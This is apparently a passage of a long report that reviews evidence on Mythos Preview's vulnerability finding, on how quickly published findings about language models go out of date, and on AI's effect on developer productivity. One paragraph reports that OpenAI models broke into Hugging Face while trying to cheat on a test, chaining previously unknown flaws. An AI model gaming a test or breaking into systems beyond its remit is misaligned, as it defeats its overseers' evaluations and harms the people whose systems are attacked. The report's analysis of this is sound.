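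The best evidence from actual use comes from Firefox, although it isn't a fixed-budget comparison. According to Wiblin, Mozilla made about 25 security fixes a month in 2025 and about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when it was using Opus 4.6 with a new harness. In April it made 423, and 271 of them came from Mythos Preview. Wiblin concludes that the harness and the new model each made a large difference. That is plausible, but the other 152 fixes in April were more than twice the monthly figure for February and March, so Mozilla must have changed something besides the model.

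XBOW, a security company with early access, ran a better-controlled test. Mythos Preview did substantially better than GPT-5.5 when both models could read a website's code but not probe the live site. This is some evidence of a real improvement in finding flaws. But XBOW thought GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most purposes, because it was much cheaper.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models were too, and that its main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious. Fewer false alarms would save a lot of work, since people have to check each report.

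### The curl result

The strongest evidence for the sceptics comes from curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In a post called *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), wrote that someone with access to the model had used it to search about 178,000 lines of curl's code. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were behavior that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug.

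Stenberg called the excitement about Mythos "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, about a dozen of them for security flaws. But Stenberg noted that the earlier tools had already found the easier problems, and that Mythos might do better on other code. The report described about twenty further bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

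Epoch AI and the security tester's essay both suggest that Mythos Preview found so little partly because people had already examined curl's code thoroughly. Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary*, posted a few weeks after the scan, weakens this explanation. It reported that the team had confirmed twelve security flaws for its next release, a project record, with half the release cycle still to go. Reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, and they were better than ever because outside researchers were using AI well. So curl still contained many flaws, and Mythos Preview's first scan had apparently missed most of them.

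This shows that one scan by Mythos Preview was far from exhaustive, but not that other models are better. Many researchers searched for weeks, and some may have used Mythos Preview too, whereas the model made only one scan, of unknown cost. Fort, AISLE's founder, says that his company also finds flaws in code that Mythos has already searched. He has a product to sell, but the curl results make his claim believable.

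### What later evidence has added

The number of published flaws kept rising. For the same 21 organizations, Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws in June and 2,500 in July. The highest monthly count before the April announcement was about 490. Epoch AI says that AI has almost certainly made flaws easier to find, but that greater interest in looking for them may explain part of the rise.

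The rise above the 2025 average was much smaller across everyone who reports to the register than among the 21 organizations. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* gives an overall average of about 1,630 high and critical flaws a month in 2025. The total was 2,926 in March 2026, before the announcement, then fell to 2,561 in April (about 57% above the 2025 average) and rose to 3,247 in May (about 99% above). The difference may be because many of the 21 were partners in Anthropic's project, but the project gave them both the model and the money, so these figures can't separate the effects of the two.

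An older trend also explains some of the rise. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* found that the number of published flaws had been growing for years, and faster since October 2022. By November 2026 the monthly total of serious flaws was 7,995. Mythos Preview can't account for all of that, since several other capable models were available by then.

The claim to have found thousands of serious flaws has held up fairly well. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had rated 6,202 flaws in free software as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved that rating. If the rest are similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are real and serious.

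In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck doubted the accuracy figure. Garrity examined Anthropic's public list about five months after the launch, when it included only 2,736 of the 26,153 findings. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 of those listed, more than the 202 that developers had fixed. But most of the others were still unfixed, so this comparison is weak evidence against the accuracy figure. The withdrawn findings are 9% of the list, about what 91% accuracy would produce, although the share could grow as developers work through the rest.

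Garrity's other finding is more damaging because it conflicts with Epoch AI's suggestion that Mythos Preview judges severity well. Among the flaws that both Claude and the software's developers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the developers rated only 51.3% that way. A team that trusted the model's ratings would treat many minor flaws as urgent.

Evidence about the danger is harder to interpret. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI help. Garrity confirmed that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. That is about the same as the rate for all flaws, and Garrity called the impact "real but modest". However, the rate would also be low if Anthropic's partners were fixing flaws before attackers could use them, and the count leaves out flaws that attackers found with AI and kept secret.

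In late July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. The models combined at least three previously unknown flaws in real systems. The break-in makes AISI's simulated networks look more realistic than critics could reasonably have assumed in April, though it isn't evidence about Mythos Preview itself. According to AISI, those networks still lacked active defenders in July. In December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest network AISI had built.

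Anthropic's prediction that an unrestricted release would be dangerous has not been tested. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of access to its most capable models, and those who qualify face fewer automatic blocks. If attacks stay rare under these conditions, the safeguards may be working, or the danger may have been smaller than Anthropic thought.

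## How long an assessment of a model stays true

Suppose researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an exam in September 2024 and it scored 68%. They could report that GPT-4o scored 68% in that month, or that language models score 68%. The second claim may already be false when the researchers publish it, because it describes a group of products that keeps changing. Later releases can't make the first claim false, since it describes a past event. Iacono (2026) uses a similar pair of sentences in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* to show how a sound experiment can lead to an outdated conclusion.

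Model age is the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it. If a study tests several models, researchers usually count from the release of the newest. Supersession occurs when a newer model from the same family becomes available. Claim currency is how far a conclusion is still supported after models and products have changed. A two-year-old study of why students trust AI answers may have good claim currency despite a high model age, while a ranking of the best models can lose its currency within a week.

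### What makes an assessment go out of date

The most obvious reason an assessment goes out of date is that the developer releases a newer model. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 74.9%. Iacono warns that the two tests used different prompts and tools, so the gap doesn't measure the improvement in the model alone. Still, a reader who relied on GPT-4o's score after GPT-5 came out would have badly underestimated what OpenAI's models could do.

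A company can also change a product without changing its name, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, whose two tested versions performed quite differently. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that ChatGPT's behavior was changing over time, which raised the question of whether its models were getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any capability. Its responses to certain prompts had changed, so people who kept using their old prompts would have got worse results, and they needed slightly different prompts to get the same performance.

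People often suspect companies of quietly weakening their models after launch. NinjaHawk (2026), a programmer, tested this suspicion on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*. The programmer first tried 2,336 exam questions, four times each. About 97% were useless for detecting small changes because the model always got them right or always got them wrong. NinjaHawk then ran the remaining 78 questions every day.

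Opus 5.5 scored 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. Both changes from the first period were smaller than their standard error of 1.8 points. The test would probably have detected a drop as small as about 4 points, or about three of the 78 questions. But the result covers one model for one month, and exam questions might not reveal a decline in other work, such as long programming tasks.

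An assessment can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because a different harness or better elicitation can improve the model's results. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games by changing the harness. The old score was still correct for the old test, but it was no longer a good estimate of what Sol could do.

Even an assessment that gives its date may need revising if the benchmark is corrected. OpenAI found that it had set up Astra's medical tests wrongly, so the model's original score was wrong even for September 2026.

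### How old the published evidence is

In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) studied 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026 that compared language models with one another or with some other standard. For each publication, Gabashvili selected the newest model identified clearly enough to be dated.

| Year of publication | Median model age | Published after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|
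| 2023 | 246 days | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 482 days | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 557 days | 91.9% |
| 2026 (to November 28) | 531 days | 97.0% |

The last column leaves out the few publications for which Gabashvili could not identify a dated successor.

The jump in the median age of tested models after 2023 overstates the change. A model released in late 2022 could be little more than a year old in a 2023 publication, so the median for that year had to be low. Gabashvili also found most of the 2023 publications through existing reviews and nearly all of the 2026 ones through new searches. Since 2024, the median has risen by only 49 days, but the oldest evidence has aged much more. A tenth of the publications tested models more than about 650 days old in 2024 and more than 1,295 days old, or over three and a half years, by 2026.

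The 97% figure doesn't measure how far behind the research is, because minor updates and much better models both count as successors. It also doesn't show that the successor did better on the task in question.

Slow peer review explains only part of the delay. Gabashvili had usable submission dates and successor dates for 538 journal articles. Of these, 494 appeared after a successor's release, and for 398 of them (80.6%), the successor was already out when the journal received the article. If journals had published every article on the day it arrived, 74% would still have appeared after a successor's release, compared with the actual 92%. The median model was 299 days old at submission, and publication took a median of another 137 days. The dates don't show whether researchers started with old models, worked slowly or had first tried other journals.

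Medical research shows a similar lag. In a 2026 study cited by Gabashvili, Kim, Landman and Sundaram examined 5,343 medical papers that named a specific generative AI model. The newest model in each paper was a median of 14.2 months old at publication, and a newer release was available for 94% of the papers. The health-related publications in Gabashvili's sample also had a median of 14.2 months, but the two samples may share many papers, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems.

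Iacono audited 40 records from July 2025 to July 2026 in more detail. The newest model in each record was a median of 281 days old, much younger than in Gabashvili's sample, partly because 14 of the 40 were preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. The median was 56 days for preprints and 395 days for journal articles. One article came out three days after acceptance, and its newest model was still about 287 days old. Iacono chose the records by hand for variety and coded them alone, so the figures don't apply to research in general. But the audit shows what authors commonly leave out. Only seven records identified the exact version of a model, and only three clearly reran some of their tests on a successor.

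### Old tests and broad conclusions

Age in days is a crude measure, because some models are already behind when they are released. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) instead measured how much less capable the tested models were than the best model publicly available at the time of the test. The study started with 112,303 records on language models, kept 18,574 that evaluated a language model, and measured capability on Epoch AI's combined scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150.

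The median gap was 10.45 points, and it grew by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which are one major version and one price tier apart, differ by 7.9 points. Some of the gap is due to the age of the tested models, but researchers also often test a cheaper model, such as GPT-4o-mini when GPT-4o is available.

The gap may be much smaller than 10.45 points. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers stated when the researchers had run their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate many of the dates. An estimate that is too late can make the gap look larger, because it compares the tested model with better models that did not exist yet. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on Epoch's scale, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report their dates may also be more careful in choosing models, so the typical gap could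 lie anywhere between 3.52 and 10.45 points.

Weak test conditions can add to the gap. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a test that falls short in nine ways, such as having no tools or no reasoning mode. If each shortcoming lets the model show 90% of what it could otherwise do, and the effects multiply, the test shows 0.9⁹, or 39%, of its capability. They acknowledge that real shortcomings don't simply multiply, since a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. But readers usually can't tell which shortcomings a test had. Among full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was on.

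This would matter little if authors limited their conclusions to the models they tested. But Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general, and the practice seems to be becoming more common.

*The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of an April 2026 paper in PLOS One, which reported that doctoral students consistently did better than generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions in the life sciences. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, which was almost two years old by then. Turner thinks the study was well designed and notes that its discussion section includes this limitation. But a reader who stops at the abstract will still come away with a conclusion about "generative AI" that the experiment could not establish.

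### When nobody can repeat the test

Researchers are moving from model to model faster than they used to. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked how often scientists used 62 language models as research tools, based on more than 108,000 papers that cited them. Use of a model typically rises after its release, peaks and then declines. Trišović defines a model's lifespan as how long its use stays above half its peak. With each later year of release, models reached their peak 27% sooner and had a 23% shorter lifespan. Models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, and those released in 2023 peaked after a year and a half.

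The figures for the newest models are the least certain. The data end in 2025, so a model from 2023 has only three yearly counts. Trišović finds the peak by fitting a curve, and a curve of that type can pass exactly through any three points. The method also leaves out any model whose use was still rising, so recent models that were adopted slowly are missing. Trišović reports that the trend survives when the analysis excludes the youngest models, so the trend is probably real, but the exact rate may be inaccurate.

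Commercial users change models much faster. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports a half-life of six weeks for models in use, based on data from Vercel, a company that hosts websites and AI applications. Most of the traffic went to models less than two months old. Vercel's customers are mainly software developers, who can switch more easily than a hospital can. Many of them will never have used the models in this year's journal articles.

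A superseded model is often still available, so anyone who doubts an old result can rerun the test until the company retires the model. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched the abstracts of biomedical papers for the models researchers had used and found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common. Of these mentions, 77.7% were of commercial models that outsiders can't download. In 42% of the mentions, the company had retired the model by the time of publication or was due to retire it within two years.

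Only 2.9% of the mentions involved a model that was no longer available when the paper appeared, so most readers had some time to check, though for some models they had very little. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after its retirement. OpenAI has scheduled the retirement of the original GPT-5 for December 2026, 16 months after its release.

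Retiring a model doesn't make a result reported with its date false, but nobody can then repeat the experiment to find mistakes. If a newer model gets a different score, nobody can check whether the model or the test setup caused the difference.

### Fifty findings tested again

A conclusion about older models might be out of date, but someone has to repeat the experiment on newer models to find out. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, did this for 50 widely cited findings. They ran each experiment on 20 large and small models from eight developers, some free to download, released between July 2024 and September 2026. They then fitted a trend line to each effect by model release date and used the line to estimate the effect on September 30, 2026.

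Queen and Zou measure relative effect size, which is the effect on a given date divided by the effect in the original paper. For example, Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that 55% of the citations in literature reviews written by ChatGPT were fake. If newer models also invented 55%, the relative effect size would be 1, and if they invented 22%, it would be 0.4. Queen and Zou call a finding expired when a fifth or less of the original effect remains, so this one would expire if 11% or fewer of the citations were fake.

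| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Failing to count letters, missing facts in the middle of long texts, inventing citations, giving up correct answers when a user objects |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Following instructions badly over several turns, social biases, inventing names of software packages, giving in to prompts designed to get around safeguards |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and matters of judgment |
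| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favoring their own answers when judging, praising whatever the user prefers, picking "random" numbers unevenly |

Most of the findings were outdated or substantially weaker within 15 months of publication. That period doesn't include the time the original model had been on the market before the paper appeared.

An expired finding can still describe a serious problem. If a model invents 11% of its citations, each independently of the others, a list of 20 will contain at least one fake about 90% of the time (1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.90), and a scientist would have to check every entry. Queen and Zou found that the newest models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely invented citations when given the original prompts, although some other models still did. Whether a finding has expired is judged by a trend across all 20 models, so the effect can remain strong in a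 few of them. Someone who uses a small, cheap model therefore can't assume that an expired problem is gone without testing for it.

Some trends also change direction. An early finding was that models prefer abstracts written by AI to those written by people. In the fitted trend, that preference has reversed, so a journal that corrects for the old bias might now be adding to the new one.

### Which findings last

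Queen and Zou found that most of the expired findings described failures that newer models no longer show. Many of these failures were on tasks with a clearly right answer, which makes them easier for developers to notice and train away. A preference is harder to correct because there may be no right answer to train toward. Users may even like the behavior, which could explain why models have become more inclined to praise whatever the user prefers.

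A finding's broad category is a poor guide to whether it still holds, though. Researchers use the word sycophancy both for giving up a correct answer under pressure and for tailoring praise to the user. The finding about the first behavior has expired, while the second behavior has grown stronger, so it would be misleading to say that sycophancy in general is either disappearing or getting worse. Differences between research areas are also uncertain because each area has so few findings. Five of the nine findings on reasoning expired, compared with six of the eleven on sycophancy and deception, which is practically the same rate.

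A few months before these results came out, Iacono proposed classifying claims by how long they are likely to stay true. Claims about scores, rankings, what AI can or can't do, and how a product behaves, such as how often it refuses requests, should become outdated fastest. Claims about error patterns should vary, since a type of mistake may persist even as it becomes rarer. Findings about people and institutions, such as whether nurses trust an AI tool, should often last longer. Queen and Zou's results fit the predictions about scores, rankings and capabilities, and about error patterns, fairly well. They provide little evidence about the last prediction, because Queen and Zou tested how models behave and not how people respond to them. Even a finding about people depends partly on the model, as METR's trial with software developers shows.

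The figure of 44% depends on which findings Queen and Zou chose, and they chose widely cited ones, which are not typical. Many are famous because the failure they reported was surprising or embarrassing, and developers have more reason to fix a well-known failure. Papers also attract attention when they report large effects, some of which were probably large partly by luck and would shrink in a repeat even if the models had not changed. Both problems make the figure higher than it would be for an ordinary set of findings. A list of studies on how people use AI might have given a much lower figure.

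Contamination could have a similar effect. The original papers and often their test questions are public, so newer models may have trained on them. A model trained on articles about earlier models miscounting the letters in "strawberry" may get that word right and still get another wrong. If so, some failures that seem fixed would reappear with new questions.

Even if the 50 findings were a random sample, chance alone could move the share that had expired by about 14 percentage points either way. The results are good evidence that many well-known claims about the weaknesses of language models are out of date, but not that 44% of all published findings are out of date.

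### Whether old studies are worthless

Most published research on language models concerns models that now have successors, which raises doubts about how long the research stays useful. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024), a review of research in cognitive science, suggested that the field should perhaps prioritize questions whose answers will last more than a few months. In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), the computer scientist Mark Finlayson says that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life".

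The objection is right about one common type of conclusion. If an abstract from 2026 states in the present tense that AI can't do something, but the evidence comes from a model released in 2024, readers should treat the claim as untested for current models rather than false.

The objection fails as an argument against the research itself, because the release of a newer model does not refute findings about an older one. The newer model may do no better on the task in question. Gringras and Salahshoor, who measured how far research lags behind the best models, likewise write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". In Queen and Zou's sample, which probably exaggerates how fast findings expire, 28 of the 50 findings had not expired, and 11 were about as strong as before or stronger. Readers who dismissed all 50 because of their age would have been wrong more often than readers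 who believed all 50 were at least partly true.

Old results are also needed to measure change. Queen and Zou could calculate the decline in fake citations only because Walters and Wilder had counted them in 2023. An organization that still uses an old model needs evidence about that model, and a study of its successor is a poor substitute.

How well a result ages depends partly on whether it is a success or a failure. Astra's contribution to the proof about gaps between prime numbers will remain evidence that AI can help with such proofs. Someone could have concluded from the first ARC-AGI-3 scores that AI can't learn the rules of unfamiliar games, but Astra later did far better. Old studies therefore tend to understate what current models can do. This matters most for dangerous capabilities, where a finding that models can't help an attacker should be retested with each major release. Old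 studies of flaws may overstate them, making current models look less reliable than they are.

Research is slow, and the more current alternative is often an announcement from the company selling the model. Someone deciding whether to use AI in a clinic may have an independent study of an old model and the developer's own test of the new one. It makes sense to use both. The study can show which kinds of mistakes to look for, and the clinic can check whether the new model still makes them.

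### What researchers can do about it

The easiest remedy is to name the exact version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" rather than "GPT-4o", which covers several versions. Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require such names, just as clinical studies must report the lot numbers of drugs. An exact name doesn't help anyone rerun a retired model, so they also recommend using downloadable models for work that others will need to reproduce over many years, and storing a copy of the model alongside the paper. But the best commercial models are usually more capable than downloadable ones, so a study that others can repeat in ten years may understate what AI can do today. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that researchers often don't question their choice of model.

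Stating which version was tested, when and how also takes little effort. "Version X, tested in September 2024 without tools, scored 68%" will still be correct in 2030. These details matter most in the abstract, because many readers read nothing else.

Publishing earlier would also help. Turner advises researchers to post a preprint before peer review, and suggests that some could skip peer review if their results would be out of date by the first round of revisions. The second suggestion goes too far for results that will influence medical care, since a current result can still be wrong. Preprints can also contain old evidence. Three preprints in Iacono's audit appeared on the same day in July 2026, and their newest models were 455 to 722 days old. Gabashvili suggests publishing the data, code and model outputs first and leaving formal review until later, which would let others check the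 work in the meantime.

Researchers can also rerun part of a study on a successor. Iacono recommends choosing a small set of cases in advance, such as difficult questions and important types of failure, because repeating everything after each release would cost too much. The results can mislead if the set consists of questions that the old model failed. Suppose a model gets each of 100 questions right half the time. Researchers keep the 50 or so that it got wrong and give them to a successor that is no better. The successor will get about 25 right, so the score will seem to rise from 0% to 50%. Researchers can avoid this by running both models on the chosen questions at the same time, but only before the company retires the old one.

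Iacono combines several of these remedies into a reporting scheme with six parts:

1. State what kind of claim the paper makes, such as a result at one point in time, a claim about current capability, or a finding about people that should outlast the model.
2. Report the exact model, the test dates, the settings and the tools.
3. When a journal accepts the paper, add a note on newer models and product changes that might affect the conclusions.
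4. If an important claim is likely to change, choose in advance a small set of cases to rerun on a successor.
5. Leave the original analysis as it was and publish any update as a separate, dated version, even if it weakens the conclusion.
6. Say what would trigger another update, and give dates in the wording of the results.

The third part probably achieves the most for the effort, since it takes about an hour and warns readers even when the authors can't afford new tests. Gringras and Salahshoor offer a 13-item checklist for similar purposes and an online tool that looks up how far the model tested in a given paper was behind the best one available. They also want funders to pay for access to better models and to make grants conditional on full reporting. That condition would give researchers a stronger reason to comply than a voluntary checklist does.

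Nobody has yet shown that readers draw better conclusions from papers that follow Iacono's scheme. Iacono applied it to the audit itself, which took two days to produce with help from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. The article names two Google models released after data collection ended, explains why they don't affect its calculations, and sets a deadline of July 17, 2027, for the next review.

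## Whether a capable model makes people more productive

An accurate, up-to-date assessment can still describe only what a model does by itself. Someone deciding whether to use the model also needs to know its uplift, which is the difference that access to it makes to what people achieve. A very capable model can have little uplift, or even slow people down, because they spend time writing instructions, waiting and checking the results.

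A programmer might need 60 minutes to fix a typical bug, while asking a model for a fix and checking the answer takes 15 minutes. If the model is right half the time and the programmer starts over when it is wrong, the average is 15 + 0.5 × 60 = 45 minutes, 25% less than without the model. A colleague who knows the code well might need only 20 minutes per bug. With the same model, the colleague would average 15 + 0.5 × 20 = 25 minutes, 25% more than without it. The model's success rate is the same in both cases, so a benchmark score alone can't predict whether the model will save time.

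### Why uplift needs a comparison group

Nobody can observe how long a person would have taken over the same task without AI, so researchers have to estimate it from other people or other tasks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the first developers to use AI tools at one software company had already been producing far more than their colleagues. Researchers who compared users with non-users would have attributed that difference to the tools. Comparing output before and after a company buys the tools can also mislead, because its staff, projects and targets may change at the same time.

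Assigning AI at random removes these problems because chance decides who uses it. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) had 96 Google engineers do the same complex task and estimated that AI reduced the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined experiments at three companies, with 4,867 developers in total. Developers who received an early tool that suggests code as they type completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be from 6% to 46%.

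Tasks that researchers invent for a study may not resemble ordinary work, and a count of completed tasks can rise just because people split their work into smaller pieces.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

METR designed a trial to avoid both weaknesses. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. On average, the developers had five years' experience with their project, and the project had about 1.1 million lines of code.

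The developers listed real tasks that they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and the average task took two hours. METR paid them $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they spent on each task, including on changes that reviewers requested.

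The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had forecast that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed that it had reduced it by 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger reductions, with economists forecasting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the trial is decent evidence that AI slowed these developers but poor evidence of how much. Before any adjustment, tasks with AI took 34% longer on average. But those tasks were slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% estimate corrects for this.

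The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, and their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But they did not know whether AI would shorten a task. To judge that, a developer has to compare the time they spent with a guess at how long the task would have taken otherwise. Some also found working with AI less tiring, which may have made it feel faster.

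According to the screen recordings, AI reduced the share of time that developers spent writing code and looking for information. But they then had to write prompts, wait, and review the output, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI.
- They knew their projects very well.
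- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects.

These explanations are tentative because the study had only 16 developers. Inexperience with the tools seems a less likely cause, since developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't.

Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or to code that a developer doesn't know. The result is also largely outdated as a claim about today's tools, which are much better than those of early 2025. The developers' mistake about their own speed may be the more lasting finding, since better models don't make it any easier to judge how fast the work would have gone without them.

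### Why METR distrusted its follow-up

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. In it, 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks, and METR again chose at random which tasks allowed AI (METR, 2026). Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) objected to posts claiming the follow-up showed an 18% productivity boost, since METR itself considers the data unreliable.

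Many developers had come to depend on AI agents. Some refused to join a study that would make them do half their tasks by hand, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Of the developers METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said that they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR believes that both problems made the estimated time saving too small, but gives no clear direction for most of the others:

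| Problem | Probable effect on the estimated time saving |
|---|---|
| Keen users of AI refused to take part | Too small, if AI helps them more than it helps others |
| Developers withheld tasks they wanted AI for | Too small, because the tasks AI helps with most are missing |
| Some developers didn't finish tasks they had to do without AI | Too small, if they gave up on the slowest ones |
| Developers did other work while an agent was running | Too small if they counted the waiting time, too large if they left out time spent supervising |
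| The quality of the work differed with and without AI | Too small if AI led to better work, too large if it led to worse work |
| Developers chose tasks that suit AI | Probably larger than the gain in the value of their work |

Withholding even a few tasks from a study can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the measured saving is zero. One participant described avoiding tasks like the two left out.

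However, the first two rows of the table rely on developers knowing where AI helps them, and METR's first trial found that they could be badly wrong about that. A developer may withhold a task because AI makes it more pleasant rather than faster. METR still thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, and experiments in which everyone gets the same tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more reason to refuse to take part.

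### What people say about their own productivity

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

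Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher may spend an hour building an interactive chart that would once have taken a week. The researcher would never have spent a week on the chart, so the gain in value is small even though the gain in speed is large.

The respondents may also have overestimated the value. They estimated in retrospect that their gain in March 2025 was 1.3 times, but METR's trial from about that time found that AI was slowing developers down. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right, but the trial gives reason to doubt the estimate. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

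The sample is also weak, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. METR still finds such surveys useful because they are cheap and can cover work that is hard to test in an experiment. It recommends asking managers about the value of their employees' work, since managers may judge it more accurately than the employees do.

### More code and more finished software

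Company records avoid the problem of self-reports, but someone has to decide what to count. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers propose and the project accepts. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

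To find out how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues measured how much each developer's output changed after they started using it, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. By this method, AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and AI may or may not have caused it. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI raised output to between about 1.5 and 2.09 times its earlier level. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because two other methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows as people use AI more.

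There is little sign that developers inflated the number of pull requests, though a public target gave them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so they were not splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The count misses some drawbacks. Each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. Spending on one AI tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, so there was no sudden drop in quality, but code that is hard to maintain can take years to cause problems.

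Output rose by about 44% in projects the company had started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. This difference helps to explain the slowdown in METR's first trial, in which developers worked on mature projects. Their general experience is a less likely explanation. He et al. found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers, and Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 developers in which the gains went to experienced ones.

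Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further toward the customer. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and estimated how output changed after adoption. The effect of using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, depended heavily on the measure:

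| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

So coding activity, which they measure by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with human bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code and decide what to release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other, and they estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If both inputs have equal weight, a standard formula with that elasticity is:

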